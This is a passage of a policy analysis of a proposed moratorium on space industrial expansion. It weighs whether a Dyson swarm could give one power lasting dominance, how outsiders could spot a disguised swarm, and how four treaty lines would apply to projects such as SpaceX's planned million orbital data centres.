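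MacAskill and Davidson argue in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* that having twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, which would be enough for military dominance. But nuclear weapons let weak countries deter strong ones. North Korea's economy is roughly a thousandth the size of the United States's, yet the United States hasn't been able to disarm it. A leader would need technology that defeated nuclear deterrence, such as a nearly perfect missile defence, and more energy wouldn't guarantee that.

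The leader in space industry might dominate everyone else without controlling them. If it used its energy to settle other stars first, everyone else could keep their independence and weapons but lose their chance at almost all the resources still unclaimed. This weaker kind of dominance is easier to achieve and is enough to defeat the purpose of a moratorium.

**Rivals might start building their own swarms at once.** Binder argues in a Forethought podcast that competition makes it hard for countries to forgo growth, and Shulman warns that a country that delays could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large as its own. Governments that understood this would not wait for the results of the leader's swarm. Stone thinks that one country might get ahead anyway, through secrecy, a huge investment, or mines and factories it already had in space. An asteroid-mining company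 would have such mines and factories, so even an innocent industry could give a country this head start.

**Others could intervene while the leader was weak.** Davidson deliberately leaves military intervention out of his analysis, but others would have plenty of time for it unless industry in space doubled very quickly. An owner that started with 1,000 tonnes of collectors would match humanity's present energy use after 13 doublings, but by then industry on Earth would probably have grown too. The owner would need 19 doublings to catch up if energy use on Earth had risen 64-fold, and 23 if people were using a tenth of the sunlight that strikes the planet. The rest of the world would therefore have the larger industry for about two decades if the owner's industry doubled every year, but for less than two years if it doubled every month.

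Governments could intervene without using force in space, because the owner's staff, bank accounts and launch sites would be on Earth. A government could shut down a company fairly easily. Stopping a project backed by a nuclear-armed state would be much harder, and a moratorium would matter most in that case.

**The leader might still need parts from Earth.** If its industry doubled every year and imported 0.01% of its collectors' mass, it would need about 22,000 tonnes of parts in the year it caught up with an Earth that used 64 times as much energy as today. Carrying them would take well over a hundred flights by the largest rockets. Other countries could see these shipments and might be able to block them. But they would have little influence if the leader made the parts at home and launched them itself, or had a stockpile.

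**Collectors would be easy to damage.** They would be thin, and radiation would wear them out even without an attack. But a swarm consists of separate objects, so an attacker could not disable it with a few hits. If an industry doubles every year, destroying half of its collectors sets it back by one year, and destroying 99% sets it back by less than seven. An attacker would also have to reach the mines and factories to keep the industry from rebuilding. Stone expects attackers to have the advantage while an industry is new and the fighting is between spacecraft, and defenders to have it once there is a swarm. If he is right, collectors are most vulnerable when intervention is most useful.

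**Better AI on Earth could outweigh more energy in space.** Stone concedes that he would be scared if he controlled a Dyson swarm with human-level AI and someone on Earth had a superintelligence. If the AI on Earth got a thousand times as much useful work from each watt, the swarm's owner would need a thousand times as much energy to do the same work, or ten more doublings. Some tasks might remain beyond the swarm's AI however much energy it had. Earth's advantage would end if the swarm's owner copied or stole the better software, which is much easier to move than factories.

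Distance would also limit what the owner could do on Earth. Sending power across the solar system is difficult, so most of the energy would have to stay where it was collected, and the owner could send only the results of using it. The owner could easily send designs and research to Earth, but not armies or factories.

None of these obstacles would reliably stop a leader that had self-sufficient factories, the best AI and the protection of a powerful state. A leader that lacked even one of the three would be much easier to restrain.

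### Whether Earth would settle the contest first

Davidson suspects that growth on Earth alone could decide the contest, in which case Stone's second stage may not add much.

The sunlight striking Earth is about 13 doublings above humanity's energy use, but waste heat would become a problem sooner. After six doublings, people would be releasing about 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of Earth's surface, roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide they have added to the atmosphere so far. Solar power on the ground would allow more growth, because Earth would absorb most of that sunlight anyway. Shulman suggests that people might capture 5% or 10% of the sunlight reaching Earth, enough for about a million watts per person, or nine to ten doublings above present use.

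Six doublings of world output would be enough for Davidson's first argument to work. Suppose again that one bloc starts with 60% of world output and that energy use rises in step with output. By the time the bloc's output has grown a hundredfold, world output has grown about 61-fold, or just under six doublings, and the bloc produces 98% of it. A bloc that started with 51% would produce 84% at the same point.

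Six doublings might take only about six years. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses the same kind of tables as Binder and also estimates a doubling time of about a year. An owner that launched 1,000 tonnes of collectors at the start of those six years and doubled them every year would end with an energy supply of less than 1% of what humanity uses now. On these assumptions, the contest on Earth would be over long before industry in space was large enough to affect it.

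This makes Stone's 70% for the first stage look reasonable, and perhaps too low. But the calculation assumes that technology doesn't spread, the part of his argument Davidson trusts least. If followers can copy the leader, several powers may reach Earth's limits together, and whoever expands into space fastest could then pull ahead. Stone's second stage and a moratorium both matter most in that case.

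A country that came to dominate Earth would still have a reason to go to space, because its rivals could begin to catch up once limits on heat or technology stopped its growth. A bloc that had fallen to 2% of world output would need fewer than six doublings to match the leader's output, so if the bloc doubled its output every year, the leader's dominance might last only another six years. If the leader took the solar system's resources during that time, its dominance would become permanent.

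A moratorium could in principle prevent that, but it would have to restrain a country with about 50 times everyone else's output. The country would probably have to accept inspectors and limits built into its machines while its rivals were still strong enough to insist on them.

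## Sorting real projects into permitted and prohibited

A limit is easiest to apply while its target is still weak, but at that stage a forbidden project may look like an ordinary business. In Stone's story of how this could happen, very capable AI arrives in 2030, governments build bases on the Moon, and one or two companies come to dominate asteroid mining. One of them starts making solar collectors from asteroid material. At first these only power its mines, but the extra power lets it mine faster and build more collectors. It ends up about five years ahead, and nobody can catch up.

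### Telling a swarm from a mine

Stone suggests the company could turn thin collectors edge-on to Earth, work on an asteroid on the far side of the Sun, or keep its collectors beside the mine and say the mine needed them. Even he gives such a disguise only about a 20% chance of working.

A commenter on his post thinks even that is too high, because most of the necessary technology doesn't exist and the people working on parts of it are scattered and short of money. The commenter compares them to a medieval blacksmith trying to become a modern battery factory. Closing that gap quickly would take a research effort that outsiders would notice.

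Other people would probably notice research on self-replicating machines, but they might not object. Ellery publishes his work on these machines openly, and a mining company would have honest reasons to pay for similar research. Very capable AI could also do much of the design work inside ordinary data centres, though building the hardware would be harder to explain.

Turning collectors edge-on to Earth is a poor way to hide them, because a collector has to face the Sun to produce power. Seen from the middle of the asteroid belt, Earth is never more than about 22 degrees from the Sun, so a working collector there would show Earth more than 90% of its area.

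A dark collector would give off heat even if it reflected little light towards Earth. One square kilometre of collectors absorbs as much sunlight as an asteroid 1.1 kilometres wide, and astronomers have already found more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids that are at least a kilometre wide. An owner at the 190-gigawatt cap considered earlier would have about 700 square kilometres of collectors, which would absorb as much sunlight as an asteroid 30 kilometres wide. Only one known near-Earth asteroid is bigger.

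Free-flying collectors would also move unusually, because sunlight would push them outwards. If they weighed 0.1 kilograms per square metre, the push would be almost 1% as strong as the Sun's gravity on them, a far larger share than for any large rock. This effect helped astronomers work out that 2020 SO, first listed as an asteroid, was an old rocket stage.

The far side of the Sun is a better hiding place. An asteroid on a nearly circular orbit, with a year 1% longer than Earth's, could stay on that side for about 50 years. But one telescope stationed far from Earth could see it, and anyone could watch the supply flights leave.

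A company could best disguise prohibited expansion by claiming that its mine needs the power, because at first that would be true. To detect the disguise, outsiders would have to compare the company's equipment with what an ordinary mine would use.

Reviewers could start by comparing the power a project can collect with the power it needs. If refining takes 30 megajoules per kilogram, a mine that refines a million tonnes a year needs about 950 megawatts, or 3.5 square kilometres of solar collectors. A company with 35 square kilometres would have to explain what the other nine tenths are for.

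**Shipments** are another clue. A company that mines for profit sends most of its refined metal to customers. If a company refines a million tonnes a year and ships only 50,000, the rest must be in storage or in new machinery. An honest company might keep most of its output for the first year or two while it builds its own refinery, so the pattern would become suspicious only if it lasted.

**Imports from Earth** may give the earliest warning, because every delivery begins with a launch. A mine that adds 10,000 tonnes of machinery a year must import 9,000 tonnes if it makes a tenth of its own equipment, but 100 tonnes if it makes 99%. If imports fall while the mine keeps growing, it is making its own machines or getting them from another site in space. A fall in imports alone doesn't show this, since a mine that has stopped growing also needs fewer deliveries.

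Suppose a mine began with one square kilometre of collectors, and outsiders became confident only once it had four times as many as it needed. It would then still be seven or eight doublings short of 190 gigawatts. That would leave more than seven years if each doubling took a year, but only about seven months if each took a month.

A company might openly describe its project as a step towards cosmic expansion. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, to approve up to a million orbital data centres. According to the FCC (2026), the company described them as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use the full power of its star. The FCC approved the application ten months later.

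### What companies have built and what they plan

Google is also interested in orbital data centres, but its Project Suncatcher so far consists of one prototype satellite. Beals (2026), in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, announced its launch on 1 October. The satellite is about the size of a fridge (Ruwitch and Brumfiel, 2026, *Google launches Project Suncatcher, a step towards AI data centers in space*) and carries four of Google's AI chips. The company wants to see how the chips cope with launch, radiation and extreme temperatures (Rojas, 2026, *Google tests AI chips in orbit with Project Suncatcher satellite*).

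SpaceX's plan, called Starmind, would add a million satellites to the about 14,000 that Scientific American counted as active when the company applied, multiplying the total about 70-fold. Neenan (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that SpaceX must put one in orbit by November 2033, half of them by November 2038 and the rest by November 2040. The approval covers satellites 70 to 75 metres across at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometres, according to Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

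Published figures for each satellite's power differ. In June, *SpaceX launches AI1 orbital satellite to power space data centers* (The News International, 2026) gave 150 kilowatts of computing for the first design, which SpaceX had only unveiled, despite the headline. In October, *Каждый спутник Star Mind от Маска получит панели мощностью свыше 250 кВт* (Jin, 2026) gave more than 250 kilowatts for the solar panels, a fifth more than the International Space Station's. Both figures could be right for the same design, since the panels must also power cooling and communications, or SpaceX may have enlarged the design between the two reports.

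The company's schedule is much faster than the FCC's. SpaceX plans to start deploying these satellites as early as 2028, according to a May 2026 article in Fortune. SpaceWar says the optimistic case for the company's shares assumes 100 gigawatts of new orbital computing a year, starting in 2028. Arise TV reports that SpaceX's board has tied part of Elon Musk's pay to data centres in space that provide at least 100 terawatts of computing, which is about five times humanity's present energy use.

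Another part of Musk's pay depends on a permanent Martian colony of at least a million people. SpaceX gives no date for it. Fortune reported in June 2026 that the company hopes to send uncrewed cargo, perhaps including humanoid robots, to Mars as early as 2028, but that its Starship rocket was still in testing. Musk has also promised "a self-growing city" on the Moon, which Jalopnik's *Even SpaceX Doesn't Believe SpaceX's Hype About Space AI And Moon Cities* contrasts with the company's warnings to investors. Sutherland writes in *From Starlink to SkyMind* that SpaceX lists asteroid mining and manufacturing on the Moon and Mars among its future markets, many of which need technology nobody has yet.

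A pay target is weak evidence that something will happen, but better evidence of what a company would do if it could. These targets matter more than usual because one person would decide. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Musk expects to control any matter that needs shareholders' approval, including the election of the board.

The asteroid companies are much smaller. AstroForge launched a probe called Odin towards a near-Earth asteroid in February 2025 and soon lost contact with it. Karman+ raised about $20 million the same month and planned its first mission for 2027. Breakthrough Starshot, announced in 2016, was on hold by 2025.

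The other projects that a moratorium might restrict are further off. Nobody mines ice on the Moon or runs an orbital solar power station that supplies Earth, although a Caltech experiment beamed a detectable amount of power from orbit to the ground in 2023. Self-expanding lunar factories, partial Dyson swarms and seed probes exist only as designs.

### Nine projects against four lines

The table applies each line separately. The departure ban requires other countries' consent for any craft that leaves the solar system. The power cap limits each owner to 190 gigawatts of generating capacity in space.

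| Project | Departure ban | Ban on self-replicating machines in space | Power cap | Ban on exclusive claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar ice mine | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed |
| Commercial asteroid mine | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed | Disputed |
| City on the Moon or Mars | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed | Disputed |
| A million orbital data centres | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Disputed |
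| Solar power station serving Earth | Allowed | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed |
| Self-expanding lunar factory | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed until it passes the cap | Allowed |
| 0.1% of a Dyson swarm | Allowed | Disputed | Prohibited | Allowed |
| Laser-driven science probe | Disputed | Allowed | Disputed | Allowed |
| Seed probe | Needs consent | Disputed | Allowed | Disputed |

The science probe is the only disputed case under the departure ban. A rule based on its path would require consent, but a rule based on its cargo would exempt it because it can't stop or build anything.

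The ban on self-replicating machines is harder to apply:

- An asteroid mine's repair workshop might be able to build a second workshop, even if the company never intended it to.
- A city would need many such workshops to survive a break in deliveries, and a "self-growing" one would expand by making more of its own machines.
- Solar collectors don't copy themselves, so a swarm would be legal if ordinary factories made it. In practice they would be far too slow, and the ban would stop the swarm by stopping the factories that could build it in time.
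- A seed probe's factory would stay switched off during the flight. The ban would apply only if lawyers had written it to cover carrying a replicator as well as running one.

Whether SpaceX's data centres exceed the power cap depends on whether inspectors count the output of the panels or the power that reaches the computers. A power station serving Earth could exceed the cap if inspectors assigned all its output to the operator, but not if they divided it among the countries that bought the electricity. The science probe itself needs almost no power, but its laser needs a lot. Pushing one kilogram to a tenth of light speed within a day would take about 55 gigawatts of light hitting the sail. If the laser wasted half its electricity and half the beam missed, as assumed earlier, it would need about 220 gigawatts of electricity. That would break the cap if the laser and its power supply were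 in orbit, but Starshot's designers planned to put theirs on the ground.

The ban on exclusive claims leaves the most room for argument:

- An ice miner might own only what it dug up, but keep others away from the best crater for decades.
- An asteroid miner that used up a small asteroid would leave nothing for anyone else to visit.
- A city would permanently occupy its site, and might choose one of the few with both sunlight and shallow ice.
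- A fleet of data centres would leave less room in the most useful orbits, even if its owner claimed none of them.
- A seed probe's owner could control a whole star system by arriving first, without making any legal claim to it.

Counting the allowed cells would be misleading, because the departure ban permits every ordinary project in the table but also permits the swarm and the factory that could build one. The cap prohibits the swarm outright, and its difficult cases are large projects that would be harmless at the size their owners now propose.

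### Following orbital data centres to the size of the world's energy supply

Orbital data centres are the best test of these lines because a company has permission to build them and has described what it wants to do next. The table is based on each satellite having 250 kilowatts of panels.

| Stage | Satellites | Power | Share of humanity's energy use | Line crossed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First satellite | 1 | 250 kW | Almost nothing | None |
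| Enough sales to make the space economy 1% of Earth's | 190,000 | 47 GW | 0.25% | MacAskill's economic trigger |
| Half of Starmind | 500,000 | 125 GW | 0.7% | None |
| Three quarters of Starmind | 760,000 | 190 GW | 1% | Power cap |
| All of Starmind | 1 million | 250 GW | 1.3% | None |
| Best low orbits full | 10 million | 2.6 TW | 14% | Ban on exclusive claims, if one owner fills them |
| Equal to humanity's energy use | 76 million | 19 TW | 100% | Ban on self-replication, if copying factories make the satellites |

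The **economic trigger** comes first if the satellites sell their computing. A satellite running 150 one-kilowatt AI chips, each rented out at $2 an hour, would earn about $2.6 million a year. The space economy would need another $500 billion a year to reach 1% of world output, and about 190,000 satellites would earn that much. Prices might fall steeply with so many more chips available, in which case it would take more satellites to reach the trigger. SpaceX, which acquired Musk's AI business, xAI, in February 2026, could also avoid the trigger altogether by using the computing to train its own models, because that use would not appear as sales.

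A limit on the number of objects in orbit, which MacAskill's Forethought essay also mentions, could take effect even sooner. But counting satellites would encourage companies to build bigger ones. If 14,000 satellites, no more than are in orbit today, each had 14 megawatts of panels, their combined capacity would exceed 190 gigawatts.

With 250-kilowatt panels, SpaceX would reach the 190-gigawatt **power cap** at about 760,000 satellites. That would happen around the end of 2039 if it met the FCC's 2038 and 2040 deadlines exactly and launched at a steady rate in between, or by about 2030 if it added 100 gigawatts of computing a year from 2028. If only the 150 kilowatts used by each satellite's computers counted toward the cap, all of Starmind would fit under it with 40 gigawatts to spare. A treaty would have to specify whether the cap applies to panel capacity or computer use, because the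 largest project anyone has approved would exceed the cap under the first measure but not the second.

There is no single point at which a project crosses the line on **exclusive claims**. Blue Origin asked the FCC to state in SpaceX's licence that the licence gives no right to particular orbits. In its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026), SpaceX replied that it had never claimed such a right, and that its satellites would occupy only 0.005% of the space between 500 and 2,000 kilometres up. That would leave room for several rival systems of the same size.

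The arithmetic is right, but it treats each orbit as a tube one kilometre wide. The International Space Station's avoidance box is much larger, and boxes that size around SpaceX's satellites would fill about 0.5% of the same space, roughly a hundred times as much. This comparison is pessimistic because satellites that share precise positions can safely fly much closer to each other than an inhabited station can to debris.

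Measuring by volume also ignores that some orbits are more useful than others. About half of the satellites would fly in near-polar orbits, where they can follow the boundary between day and night and stay in almost constant sunlight. SpaceX's example layout stacks them in 44 rings, each with more than 11,000 satellites about four kilometres apart. Those rings take up about 70 of the 1,500 kilometres between the lowest and highest altitudes, or nearly 5%. Rivals could turn their rings by a few degrees and still get plenty of sunlight, so the share of useful orbits taken is lower than 5%, but probably much higher than 0.005%.

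If owners stacked rings at the same spacing from 500 to 2,000 kilometres, they could fit about ten million satellites, producing 2.6 terawatts. A company that filled every ring would occupy the best low orbits but supply only 14% as much energy as humanity uses. To keep growing, it would have to accept more time in Earth's shadow, move farther out or put satellites in orbit around the Sun.

Launching everything from Earth would become difficult well before the fleet matched humanity's energy use. At that scale, the panels alone would weigh 190 million tonnes if they were like those on today's spacecraft. According to Fortune, SpaceX has launched more than 80% of the mass that reached orbit each year since 2023, roughly 7,400 tonnes. The company expects Starship to eventually carry millions of tonnes a year. Even at five million tonnes a year, launching the panels would take 38 years, and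 the first ones would probably have worn out by then.

Satellites' lifespan also limits how large a fleet steady production can sustain. If SpaceX added 100 gigawatts a year and each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 500 gigawatts, less than 3% of humanity's energy use. Reaching Musk's 100 terawatts with the same lifespan would require adding 20 terawatts a year. Lighter panels would help, since 19 terawatts of the very light collectors considered earlier would weigh only 7 million tonnes, but satellites also need computers and radiators, which add weight.

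These limits explain the interest in a lunar factory. The one in SpaceX's long-range plans would not need to copy itself to exceed humanity's energy use, but building a factory that large from parts sent up from Earth would be an enormous job. Self-replicating machines could build it on the Moon from a small first delivery. A ban on such machines would apply when the first copy started work, possibly before the owner had a gigawatt of power there.

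The **departure ban** never applies to this path, because SpaceX could follow it to five times humanity's energy use, or to a complete Dyson swarm, without sending anything out of the solar system.

### Combining the lines

Each line has gaps that another could close. The table compares some combinations.

| Lines combined | Dangerous project that could still escape | Ordinary project restricted by mistake |
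|---|---|---|
| Departure and exclusive claims | A Dyson swarm | An ice mine on one of the few best sites |
| Departure and self-replication | A huge lunar factory that doesn't copy itself | A city that makes its own machines |
| Self-replication and power | A slow seed probe that carries its factory switched off | A city that makes its own machines, and very large data-centre fleets |
| Departure and power | Factories that copy themselves below the cap and wait for the ban to expire | Very large data-centre fleets and power stations |
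| Departure, self-replication and power | Parts that an owner stockpiles and assembles when the ban expires | All the projects in the two rows above |

A departure ban and a ban on exclusive claims would be the easiest pair to adopt, because the second is close to existing law. But neither would restrict a Dyson swarm, which is the main danger inside the solar system.

The departure ban and the power cap complement each other much better. A slow seed probe needs too little energy for the cap to stop it, but the ban would, because the probe has to leave the solar system to reach another star. The ban wouldn't apply to a swarm that stays in the solar system, but the cap would stop it because it must produce more than 190 gigawatts. Neither rule would affect small mines or early settlements.

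The pair would still give little warning of very fast growth. An owner just below the cap could have a complete set of factories ready to copy themselves. If the factories doubled every month, the owner would match humanity's energy use less than seven months after passing the cap. Adding a ban on self-replication would prevent this but would also stop a Martian city from making its own machines.

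A size threshold could separate the two. Suppose the ban on self-replication applied only to owners with more than 10 gigawatts in space. A city of a million people could then use 10 kilowatts per person, about four times the present world average, and build whatever machines it liked. A larger owner could keep growing to the 190-gigawatt cap, but only with machines that didn't copy themselves. An owner that broke the rule at 10 gigawatts would need about four more doublings to reach the cap, so outsiders would have about four years to notice if its capacity doubled every year, or about four months if it doubled every month.

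The threshold would have to apply to everything an owner ran. SpaceX plans both data centres and cities, and its data centres would pass 10 gigawatts at just 40,000 satellites. Its Martian city would then lose the right to make its own machines because of satellites around Earth. The power cap creates the same conflict, since a company that used its whole allowance on data centres would have none left for a city. Giving settlements a separate allowance would solve this, but an owner could then present a large industry as a settlement.

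Owners could also divide a project among several companies. This would matter near the threshold, but it couldn't hide a swarm. Even if each company used its full 190 gigawatts, a country would need 100 companies to match humanity's energy use and hundreds of billions to capture 0.1% of the Sun's light.

Prohibiting solar power for Earth would be a more serious mistake. Supplying a tenth of the world's electricity would take about 360 gigawatts at the ground, and perhaps twice that in orbit to make up for losses, so a single operator couldn't do it under the cap. Dividing the output among the receiving countries when applying the cap would allow the project, but the operator would still control the equipment and could redirect the power to its own factories or computers.

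Adding a ban on exclusive claims to any of these combinations would help latecomers reach scarce ice and sunlit ridges, which the other lines don't address. The ban would do little against a swarm, and it would restrict the first ice mines long before any other rule applied. The register of scarce sites described earlier could limit the restriction on those mines.

Prohibiting Starmind may be the clearest mistake. At 250 gigawatts, it would supply 1.3% as much power as humanity uses, which is far too little to dominate anyone. Raising the cap to one terawatt would leave room for four constellations of that size, but would shorten the warning time by between two and three doublings of space industry. That is more than two years if the industry doubles every year, but less than three months if it doubles every month.
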